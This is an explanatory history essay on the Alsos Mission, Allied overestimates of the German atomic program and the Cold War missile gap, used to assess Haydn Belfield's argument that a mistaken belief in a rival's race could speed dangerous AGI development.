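# The Alsos Mission, the German bomb program and mistaken AI races

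## Why the Allies feared a German bomb

The Alsos Mission was an Allied intelligence unit that followed the armies into Europe between 1943 and 1945 to learn how far German nuclear work had progressed. It found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, after the United States had spent years racing to build one first. Some people who think about AI, including Haydn Belfield in a 2022 essay, cite the case because they worry that a similar false belief about a rival could speed up dangerous AI development.

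### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Hahn's former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split. Frisch called this fission. Each fission releases energy and a few spare neutrons. If at least one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the process keeps itself going as a chain reaction. A reactor (called a "pile" during the war) holds the reaction steady, while in a bomb it multiplies until the material explodes.

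Natural uranium will not explode because only 0.7% of it is U-235, the isotope that splits readily, and nearly all the rest is U-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons. One route to a bomb is therefore to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of U-235. The two isotopes behave alike chemically and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so high enrichment takes many repeated steps, and in the 1940s it required enormous plants.

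The other route uses a reactor. Engineers embed natural uranium in a moderator, a substance such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons are far better at splitting U-235. U-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into a short-lived element, then into plutonium, which also splits readily. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, point out that scientists on both sides could infer all this from June 1940 onward, when two Berkeley physicists published the decisive result in an open journal.

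### Grounds for alarm

The German state took an interest within months of the discovery of fission. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in several countries, traces the program to April 1939, when a colloquium at Göttingen led to a letter to Abraham Esau, the head of physics at the Reich Research Council. In a separate letter on 24 April, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. Esau convened a group that month, which became known as the first Uranium Club. When war broke out, Army Ordnance took over the group, put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge and recruited Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist.

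Peter Debye brought some of this news to America in January 1940, after the army pushed him out as director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. He reported that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics or isotope separation was going in and out of his old institute. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) calls the resulting fear reasonable and attributes much of it to personal acquaintance. Many leaders of the Manhattan Project had studied in Germany. Heisenberg had toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down every job his old friends offered him, and most of them concluded that he was a nationalist who would serve his country in the coming war. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, later said in an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum that the whole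 project "was built on fear", and that the refugee scientists felt this fear because they had learned their physics from the Germans.

Conquest also gave Germany the uranium mine at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia, a large stock of Congolese ore in Belgium and, from 1940, the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, the world's only large producer of heavy water. Jeremy Bernstein recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1992 that nobody could think of any use for heavy water except a uranium chain reaction. The Germans needed it because their graphite absorbed too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* blames a faulty measurement by the physicist Walther Bothe, but Popp and colleagues argue that he measured correctly and that German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite.

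Norsk Hydro's heavy water was good evidence of German reactor research but poor evidence that a bomb was approaching. Houghton estimates the plant's output at 120 kilograms a month and writes that at full capacity it could easily have supplied an aggressive bomb program. But the first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in May 1944, held about 6,300 kilograms, according to figures in Popp and colleagues. At 120 kilograms a month, Norsk Hydro would have needed more than four years to fill it, and even that reactor was too weak to make plutonium efficiently.

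The first warning to reach the top of the American government came from Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had worked in Berlin and patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, said that a single uranium bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. Roosevelt responded by appointing a committee, but its first grant was only $6,000, and by November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research.

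### Estimates of a German lead

Fear peaked in the summer of 1942. Houghton has collected from the archives a series of estimates written or received by Arthur Compton, the Chicago physicist who then led the American bomb research in practice, and Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime science office.

| Date | Who held it | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1942 | Szilárd, to Compton | Germany may already have a chain reaction | A rumor that had passed from a German physicist through his son and a friend of Szilárd's |
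| 20 June 1942 | Eugene Wigner, physicist | Material for at least one bomb by summer 1943 | The American production plan, applied to Germany |
| 22 June 1942 | Compton, to Bush | German bombs in 1943, a year before American ones | The assumption that Germans knew what Americans knew about plutonium |
| 26 June 1942 | Harold Urey, chemist, to Bush | A one-year head start; an isotope plant running by summer 1943 | The assumption that Germans had worked no less efficiently |
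| 15 December 1942 | Bush, to the vice president, secretary of war and army chief of staff | Possibly six months to a year ahead | By his own admission, "almost no real information" |

(Wigner's memorandum was still secret when Houghton wrote; he reconstructed its drift from other sources.)

Apart from Szilárd's rumor, these figures contain hardly any information about Germany. They were calculated from the American timetable by assuming that the Germans were equally competent and had a head start, since fission had been discovered in Germany. Progress at home therefore made the enemy look more dangerous, which is how Houghton explains the timing. In the first half of 1942, American scientists learned that a bomb would need less material than they had thought and would explode with at least three times the force. Most of the news about Germany was a year or more old by then, but the scientists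 had become more confident that a bomb could be built. Some were so anxious about a radioactive attack on Chicago, which they expected at Christmas 1942, that they sent their families to the country.

That same June, however, the German army had already decided to give up the uranium work, and Heisenberg and his colleagues had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, not to expect a bomb in time for the war.

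### The evidence against a crash program

In March 1940, Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, and Otto Frisch wrote the memorandum that first explained how a U-235 bomb could work. In an oral history recording published by the American Institute of Physics, Peierls said that British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, what to look for in Germany. He sent a list of people worth watching, with Heisenberg at the top. British intelligence replied that this name was peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and there was no record that he had ever left Britain.

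Horrified, Peierls decided to do his own intelligence work. A German physics journal printed every university's lecture list each semester, and he reasoned that nobody could fake such a list, since local people would notice if a professor was not there. The lists showed nearly all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A British or American list would have looked quite different. But Heisenberg was not lecturing, and a Leipzig student whose subject would have interested him thanked somebody else for help. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was "up to something", but that the work as a whole was mild and that there was "no crash program". By contrast, *The Nazi Atomic Bomb*, a student thesis (Preston, 2016), cites a *New York Times* report of May 1940 that every German scientist in the field had received orders to drop all other research.

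Peierls was speaking long after the war, with the benefit of hindsight, but papers from the time support his account. Popp and colleagues describe a report of August 1942 in which Peierls and his colleague Klaus Fuchs reviewed about six months of German publications. They found a few papers relevant to a bomb, mostly on minor matters, and their tone was calm. In an earlier report, probably from late 1941, Fuchs had examined a German paper on the energy needed to separate isotopes. He noted that its author had not tried to apply the calculations to a large plant, and added that the paper might be a "blind".

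Germany's published research was much larger than these samples. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published in German journals during the war. Some were by Heisenberg, Hahn, Bothe and Harteck, whom a bomb project could hardly have spared. Heisenberg also edited a book on cosmic rays, and Soviet scientists inferred from it that Germany was not working on a bomb. The Americans probably never studied this literature systematically.

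On 4 March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Manhattan Project, wrote to Furman about a new German paper on the decay of U-238 by two of Heisenberg's co-workers. Taken at face value, the paper showed that the Germans were very far behind. Oppenheimer warned that it might instead reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance" on the point that mattered most. The paper was in fact a secret report from January 1942, which the Germans released unchanged two years later.

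His caution was sensible for one paper but is much harder to justify for 500, because a deception on that scale would have used up the working hours of the people who were supposed to be building the bomb. The delay in publication weakens this argument somewhat, since a paper printed in 1944 could describe work done in 1942, but the lecture lists had no such delay.

### What the British concluded, and what reached Washington

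Britain had watched German physics since the spring of 1940, when a committee of scientists advising the government on the bomb listed Germans to follow. British intelligence officers knew about the Belgian uranium and about German efforts to get more heavy water from Norway. According to Houghton, they never found a link between the scientists, the materials and the kind of industry that a bomb would require. By the autumn of 1943, the British seem to have been sure that Germany could not complete such a large project before the war ended. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who escaped to Britain that autumn, later recalled that intelligence reports had already made this "quite clear", according to *New Insights?*, a paper on Heisenberg's 1941 visit to Copenhagen.

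Watson (2018) goes further in a popular account, *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*. He says that Britain knew from mid-1942 that there would be no German bomb and let the Americans "work on in the dark" until the end of 1943. He relies mainly on Paul Rosbaud, a British informant in Berlin, who is said to have heard in June 1942 that the German leadership had decided against a bomb. Watson also cites reports from Norway and an observation by Reginald Jones, a British scientific intelligence chief, that German journals had suddenly begun to print fission research held back since 1940 or 1941.

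The Fuchs–Peierls report proves that British analysts who read the German literature in 1942 saw little to fear, but the charge of deliberate concealment is unconfirmed. Houghton, who devotes part of his study to what the British knew, reports no decision to conceal anything, and neither do Popp and colleagues. Britain's actions also suggest that it was not certain. It sent commandos against the Norwegian plant in November 1942 and again in February 1943, and most of the men on the first raid died. It is also unclear whether a prompt warning would have stopped the American project, since Roosevelt approved the move from research to production on 17 June 1942, about a week after Rosbaud is supposed to have heard the news.

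Most of the silence has a duller explanation, which is that the Manhattan Project had no regular intelligence link with London until January 1944, when Furman and another officer, Horace Calvert, went to meet their British counterparts. Each side expected to be the senior partner, and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, meant to take what information he could and give back as little as possible. Before then, it was often the worrying intelligence that crossed the Atlantic, such as Urey's news from British sources in December 1941 that Germany was making a moderator from Norwegian heavy hydrogen. Even Bohr may have added to the alarm. He told Furman in December 1943 about his 1941 talk with Heisenberg, and Houghton infers from Bohr's postwar letters that he described Germany as doing everything it could to get the bomb.

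### Why silence did not reassure Groves

Groves took charge of all American atomic intelligence in the autumn of 1943 and inherited almost no information. Bush had tried to locate German bomb plants by their demand for electricity, but gave up in September 1942 because Germany had enough spare power to hide them. The Allies were receiving plenty of information about German rockets, because people on the ground could watch the test flights, but almost none about uranium. Watson treats this contrast as a sign that no bomb project existed. By Houghton's account, however, the Americans concluded that a program so well hidden must be very important. They also interpreted the open publication of nuclear research as a trick to make the Allies think that Germany had lost interest.

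The absence of signs of a German bomb program was evidence against one only if such a program would probably have produced them, and Groves and his advisers had reasons to doubt that it would. They knew how large their own plants were, but Oppenheimer told Furman that the Germans might have found a way to separate isotopes in a "kitchen sink", or might have hidden a plant among the other works of a big chemical company. Groves worried most about plutonium, which needed less industry, and he expected the Nazis to save time by exposing prisoners to the radiation. His worry was reasonable, since Popp and colleagues, with all the records open to them, still judge that Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. They also accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have taken the journals as proof.

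This reasoning left almost nothing that could have reassured Groves from a distance, because he treated alarming reports as evidence and calm ones as possible deception. Underestimating the German program also seemed far worse than overestimating it, since it could mean Hitler with an atomic bomb rather than wasted money. So Groves acted on the worst case. American bombers attacked the Norwegian plant in November 1943, and the army's chief of staff was told in plans for raids on research institutes in Germany that killing the scientists there would be "particularly advantageous". Groves could not inquire too openly, because that might show the Germans that America had its own bomb project. The only way he saw to be sure was to send people to Europe to question the scientists themselves.

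## What the Alsos Mission found, and why the American project continued

The Allied invasion of Italy in September 1943 gave Groves his first opportunity. That autumn, at the suggestion of the army's chief of staff, he set up the Alsos Mission, with staff from the Manhattan Project, army and navy intelligence, and Bush's science office. Alsos is Greek for "grove". Groves disliked the pun but kept the name because changing it would have attracted attention. The mission's commander, Boris Pash, was a security officer who had investigated suspected Soviet espionage at Berkeley.

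### Italy and France

Pash took four scientists to Italy and waited for Rome to fall. By March 1944 most of the team had gone home with detailed reports on German rockets and almost nothing on uranium. Rome fell in June, and officers then questioned the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick. According to the Nuclear Museum, both men said they had done no atomic research for the Germans, and they suspected that a German bomb would take at least a decade. Their estimate was encouraging, but neither had worked in the German program.

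The army formed a larger mission for France, with Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific chief. Goudsmit was a Dutch-born physicist who spoke several European languages and knew many of the people he would be looking for. According to a 2007 HistoryNet article, he was also chosen because he had not worked on the American bomb and so had no secrets to give away if the Germans captured him.

Pash's team entered Paris on 25 August 1944, close behind the first French tanks, and found the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in his laboratory. He named the Germans, including Diebner and Bothe, who had come to use his cyclotron, a particle accelerator for nuclear experiments. In Belgium, company records showed that more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium had gone to Germany. Clues from France and the Netherlands pointed to the University of Strasbourg, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's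 closest collaborators, had a post.

### The Strasbourg papers

The mission reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found a nuclear laboratory on the hospital grounds, where the physicists were pretending to be medical staff. Weizsäcker had fled and the others would not talk, but he had left his papers behind. Goudsmit and a colleague, Fred Wardenburg, read them one evening by candlelight while German guns shelled the city. The files included correspondence with Heisenberg, and Goudsmit recalled that they "let out a yell at the same moment" as they read.

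The Alsos investigators had learned that the Germans had not begun to separate U-235 and had started to build a reactor but had never achieved a chain reaction. Germany therefore had no enriched uranium, and without a working reactor it could not have made plutonium. Goudsmit judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time.

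These papers were much better evidence than the lecture lists and journals that had reassured Peierls. The Germans had written them for their own use, so Groves could not easily dismiss them as a trick. The papers also showed where the remaining work was going on, so the mission could check them. But they described only what Weizsäcker's circle knew, and Germany could still conceivably have had a separate project that the professors had never heard of.

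Mott (1948), reviewing Goudsmit's memoir *Alsos*, wrote that Strasbourg gave the mission its first certain proof, but few people felt so certain at the time. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, writes that Goudsmit himself wanted confirmation and that Groves was not entirely convinced until the spring of 1945. In December 1944, a German offensive in the Ardennes surprised Allied intelligence and made officers less willing to trust their other assessments. When a V-2 rocket did unusual damage near Antwerp, Wardenburg had to confirm that it had not been a small nuclear explosion.

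In a January 1944 letter to the British field marshal John Dill, Groves agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" until somebody had explained away Germany's supply of uranium and its scientists' early interest in fission. The Strasbourg papers did not account for all that uranium. In April 1945, the mission found about 1,000 tons of uranium ore and compounds in a plant at Stassfurt. Stassfurt was in the zone promised to the Soviet Union, so the Americans spent ten days trucking the material west.

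### Haigerloch and Farm Hall

The last German reactor experiment was in a cellar at Haigerloch, a small town in southwest Germany in the path of the French army. Groves wanted to get there before the French, and American officers planned to drop an airborne division on the area, but Pash drove in instead on 22 April 1945, followed by a battalion of engineers. The reactor was designed to use cubes of ordinary uranium metal in a tank of heavy water, but both materials were missing. Searchers found 1.5 tons of uranium and three drums of heavy water buried in a field, and a sealed drum of documents in a cesspool. Pash's men captured Weizsäcker and 24 other scientists in nearby Hechingen, and Hahn in Tailfingen. On 2 May Pash found Heisenberg at his home in the Bavarian Alps.

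The British interned ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August 1945 the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. The prisoners did not know about the microphones, so their surprise was probably genuine. Popp and colleagues, who studied the transcripts, call the prisoners' ignorance of nuclear weapons almost unbelievable. They conclude that Heisenberg had never tried to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. Heisenberg told the others he had "always known" that U-235 and fast neutrons would make a bomb, but he did not say when he had worked this out.

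### How far behind Germany was

By the end of the war the gap was enormous, as figures collected by Popp and colleagues show.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About 10 million marks | About $2 billion |
| Heavy water in one pile | About 1,400 kg (spring 1945) | About 6,300 kg (May 1944) |
| Uranium metal | About 13,700 kg produced in the whole war | Over 100,000 kg in one reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
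| First self-sustaining reactor | Never | December 1942, in Chicago |
| Cyclotrons running in 1939 | None | Nine |

The 10 million marks Germany spent were worth $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, so the Americans spent about 500 times as much. But Germany's economy was smaller, and Popp and colleagues estimate that 2 billion marks would have burdened it about as much as $2 billion burdened America. By that measure, the American effort was 200 times as large. Germany could have afforded a project of that size, since it spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket.

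Germany and the United States were roughly level in pile research until the middle of 1942. Around May, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig built a pile that multiplied neutrons, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago did the same a month or two later. Neither pile could sustain a reaction without an outside source of neutrons. The Leipzig pile held only 570 kg of uranium and 140 kg of heavy water, while Fermi's contained some 32,000 kg of graphite. Fermi built his first self-sustaining reactor that December with more than ten times as much graphite and over 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide, but Heisenberg never received enough material to build one.

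American scientists were therefore right in 1942 to think that German reactor physicists might be as far along as they were, but they wrongly assumed that the German state would also pay for the factories. Wellerstein notes that the Germans had given up the bomb as too costly and thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed, so fear of an American bomb did not make them reconsider.

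### Whether the German scientists tried

Mark Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, writes that Army Ordnance alone decided to keep the German project small, more than half a year before the scientists met Speer in June 1942. The war was going badly, important materials were scarce and a bomb was a distant prospect. Heisenberg later implied that he and his colleagues had steered the research away from weapons for moral reasons. Walker finds no documents to support this, and asks why they would have sabotaged something they did not think anyone could finish before the war ended.

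Historians still disagree about how hard the scientists worked toward a weapon. Walker says in a 2024 book, quoted by Popp and colleagues, that the answer "depends on the meaning of 'try'". In his account, the Nazi state did not try in the sense of making the necessary industrial effort, but the scientists did try in the sense of making as much progress as possible with the materials available. Popp and colleagues reject the claim about the scientists and argue that Germany never started a bomb program that could have failed.

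Both sides can cite a long report written for Army Ordnance, which Popp and colleagues date to February 1942. Walker emphasizes that it strongly recommended an industrial effort to build a reactor and produce bomb material. Popp and colleagues emphasize that its technical chapters, which summarized 140 secret reports, described no work on plutonium, even though its introduction and conclusion praised plutonium as an explosive. They add that no one in the German project had studied how a bomb would explode, although Frisch and Peierls had worked out the essentials in only a few days. Heisenberg also helped block a plan to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, where it could have made plutonium for study.

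Popp and colleagues have the stronger case on bomb design, because scientists trying their hardest to build a weapon would surely have spent a few days estimating how much material it needed. Walker is more persuasive about the reactor, which the scientists worked on until the last weeks of the war, knowing it could produce an explosive. Both accounts support Goudsmit's main finding, since neither includes a German attempt to build the industry for a bomb.

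Goudsmit's explanation for the failure is more doubtful. He blamed Nazi ideology, German arrogance and Heisenberg's mistakes. Walker argues that grief affected Goudsmit's judgment, since the Nazis had murdered his parents, and that Goudsmit was wrong to deny that the Germans had seriously considered plutonium.

The historian Rainer Karlsch claimed in 2005 that Germany had tested nuclear devices near the end of the war. Popp and colleagues reply that the fusion bombs he describes were impossible. Wellerstein also finds the thesis unconvincing, but thinks Karlsch's documents show limits to what the mission recovered.

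### Why the finding did not stop the project

In his memoir, Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

Senior officials had begun to worry less about Germany before the mission reached Strasbourg. Wellerstein compares two briefings that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gave to members of Congress. In February 1944 Stimson said that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was using the German threat to justify money already spent. He said that America "had been in a serious race", and Bush told the same meeting that the Americans were probably well ahead.

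Japan had been a possible target for even longer. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting where the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb. Most members favored a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Several historians have concluded that officials never systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. The project thus had two purposes from early on, to deter Germany and to attack Japan, and the Strasbourg papers affected only the first.

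The timing also favored continuing. The first large plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, started up in September 1944, two months before Goudsmit read the papers. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, began to receive plutonium from Hanford in February 1945. Stopping in between would have meant abandoning a $2 billion project just as it began to produce results, during the war with Japan. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the cost and momentum were so great that stopping was out of the question.

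Stopping the project would also have put reputations at risk. On 27 March 1945 Groves recorded a conversation with the undersecretary of war, who had asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no such rumors, and that backing out would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element", but not the need to go ahead.

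Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Szilárd recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, thought in the spring of 1945 that the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Both men opposed the bomb's use and gave these accounts years later. But the removal of the uranium from Stassfurt shows that by April 1945 Americans were working to keep nuclear materials out of Soviet hands.

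### Why most scientists stayed

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that when this became evident, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he heard the mission's findings from James Chadwick, the head of the British team. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

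The news probably confirmed what Rotblat already believed. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said that he had stopped fearing a German bomb as soon as he arrived in early 1944, because he saw how much effort the project required of the Americans, even with their industry intact. He concluded that the Germans must be far from a bomb, whereas Compton had concluded from American progress in 1942 that they must be close. Rotblat still stayed for most of 1944.

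Security officers tried to hide Rotblat's reason for leaving. They showed Chadwick a file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going and, according to the essay in The New York Review of Books, threatened him with arrest. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

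People stayed on the project after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. Everyone knew about the surrender, so secrecy cannot explain why they stayed, though it may have kept some of them from learning what the mission had found. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), Rotblat recalled that the project continued at the same pace. Wellerstein thinks the Los Alamos scientists seem to have realized by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. Byers writes that it was also common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

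Rotblat had talked to colleagues before the ban, and he asked others in later years. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Rotblat had made the opposite choice and judged them harshly, but Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a similar account of himself, telling the BBC that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

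Secrecy probably did more to prevent collective action. Some of Rotblat's colleagues agreed that the project should have stopped once the German threat was gone, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat could not tell anyone why he was leaving, so they could not learn that he had left because he shared their view.

Scientists in Chicago, who had largely finished their part of the work, organized more successfully, although the army ordered the younger ones to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before any military use. An official panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and the physicist Ernest Lawrence replied within days that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

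Szilárd then wrote a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first bomb test, which 69 colleagues in Chicago also signed. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but Germany's defeat had ended this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilárd, whose letter of 1939 had first warned Roosevelt about a German bomb, now asked for limits on the bomb's use but not for an end to its production. The petition went through army channels, and Truman apparently did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima.

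## Belfield's argument from the German bomb and the missile gap

Szilárd's path from the letter of 1939 to the petition of 1945 is one of two stories in Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022). The other is about Daniel Ellsberg, who in the late 1950s was a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force.

In both decades, Belfield writes, able and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian rival to a decisive weapon. So they called for and joined what he calls a sprint, a crash program on a national scale like the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. But the rival was not sprinting, so the main effect of the American effort was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner, by perhaps ten years for the atomic bomb and five for large forces of long-range missiles.

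Belfield fears a repeat with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. People who worry about AI might decide that a rival has a more than 10% chance of building AGI first, and support a sprint to beat it. He thinks the most likely version is an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. If China were not sprinting, the project would mainly bring about AGI sooner, before anyone had solved the safety problems.

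The essay relies on the fact that Germany had no serious bomb program, but it does not name the Alsos Mission. It takes its history mainly from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. Belfield was struck by the memoir's description of RAND. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks there in his first summer and turned down a generous pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk say similar things about pensions.

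### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. The Soviets first tested one successfully in August 1957, over a year before the Americans, and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In November a government-appointed commission produced the Gaither Report, which warned of a coming period of maximum danger. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, explained at the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that people feared Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by about 1961, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

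American intelligence agencies quantified this fear in a series of joint estimates. The first three figures below come from the CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and from the June 1961 estimate.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
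| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

The true number in 1961 was four, against about forty American ICBMs.

Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. American analysts had predicted 500 Soviet bombers, partly because the Soviets had repeatedly flown the same aircraft past foreign observers at a 1955 air show. When CIA economists worked out that Soviet factories could not be building so many, other analysts decided that Moscow must be spending the money on missiles and applied the same number to them.

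Belfield, following Ellsberg, writes that the estimate of 7 June 1961 gave the Soviets only four ICBMs. But that estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gave 50–100 launchers, and the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented from its range. The large reduction came on 21 September, in an estimate that the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still put the number at about 50. John Prados, another historian on the panel, said the number four never appeared in any national estimate. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that he heard it at the Pentagon in September 1961, from people who should not have told him.

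The missile gap was still false, but officials were never simply told "four". The September estimate also predicted 75–125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, so officials had reason to think the Soviet buildup was only delayed.

The analysts faced the same difficulty as Groves. They could monitor Soviet test flights but had almost no evidence about production or deployment, and according to the CIA review, they concluded that missiles might have been deployed even though they had no firm evidence of it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Prados, he also had a spy in the Pentagon with access to the American estimates.

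There was also less alarming evidence. The June 1961 estimate described Soviet testing as going ahead "at a deliberate pace rather than on a 'crash' basis", which is close to what Peierls had concluded about German physics from lecture lists. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and depended on railways, and in about 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few while they developed a better one. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence made more accurate ICBM estimates. So did the US Army and Navy, whose guess was "a few". Ellsberg's colleagues assumed that the two services were trying to hold down the Air Force's budget, and he heard the word "treasonous" used.

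### The buildup that followed anyway

After the September estimate, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* still recommended buying more missiles. By 1962, the Americans had 156 ICBMs and the Soviets 44, according to Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*. The United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles. Tim Naftali, a historian on the JFK Library panel, said the reason was political, as nobody wanted to risk a Soviet surge that would leave America behind in four years. According to Ellsberg, McNamara thought 400 missiles would be enough but feared impeachment if he settled for fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also recalled that the members of an official review of what the new numbers meant asked whether American forces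 were adequate, but not whether there could be too many.

Correcting the mistake in public was also dangerous. In October 1961, in a speech Ellsberg had influenced, the deputy secretary of defense announced that the United States was ahead. Naftali argues that Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, responded by putting pressure on the Americans around the world, and that this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Kennedy could have told Khrushchev this through a back channel, but nobody in his administration seems to have suggested it.

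Ellsberg had thought of the Soviet leaders as Hitlers with nuclear weapons. Learning that they had only four missiles "virtually demolished" that premise, because a country bent on conquest would have built many more while it had the chance. In a passage that Belfield quotes, Ellsberg says that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem: "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe."

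### Belfield's three lessons

Belfield's main advice is to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before backing a sprint of one's own, and he lists signs that might reveal an AI sprint. He thinks accurate information about Germany in 1942 or the Soviet Union in 1957 could have prevented a dangerous escalation.

Belfield also advises caution when people insist on secrecy. Security officers kept Rotblat from explaining why he left Los Alamos, and Ellsberg could not tell RAND about the four missiles because he and his colleagues would have lost their access to secrets. The missile gap offers an even better example, which Belfield does not use. President Eisenhower doubted the gap and had photographs from the U-2 spy plane, but he could not rebut his critics without revealing how he knew. He had a good reason for secrecy, but it kept him from calming the public when he was the person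 best placed to do so.

The third lesson is that experts should not give up their power too easily, because a sprint needs scientists both to argue for it and to do the work. One commenter on the essay objected that the atomic scientists had used their power effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that experts should not join the advocates of a sprint because they think it will happen anyway, and that they can leave if the race turns out to be imaginary. He gave the example of the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer, Fermi and others strongly opposed building in 1949. They carried on working after the government overruled them. Ellsberg thought his own father, a factory designer, was the only person who left over the bomb.

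### Three doubtful claims

Belfield writes that Hitler decided against an atomic program in June 1942. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a July 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that developed his argument, repeats this. But by Walker's account, Army Ordnance had made that decision some months earlier. Belfield's conclusion still holds, because Germany did not sprint to build a bomb, whoever made the decision. But his advice to check becomes harder to follow, since a spy watching Hitler would probably have missed a funding decision by army officials.

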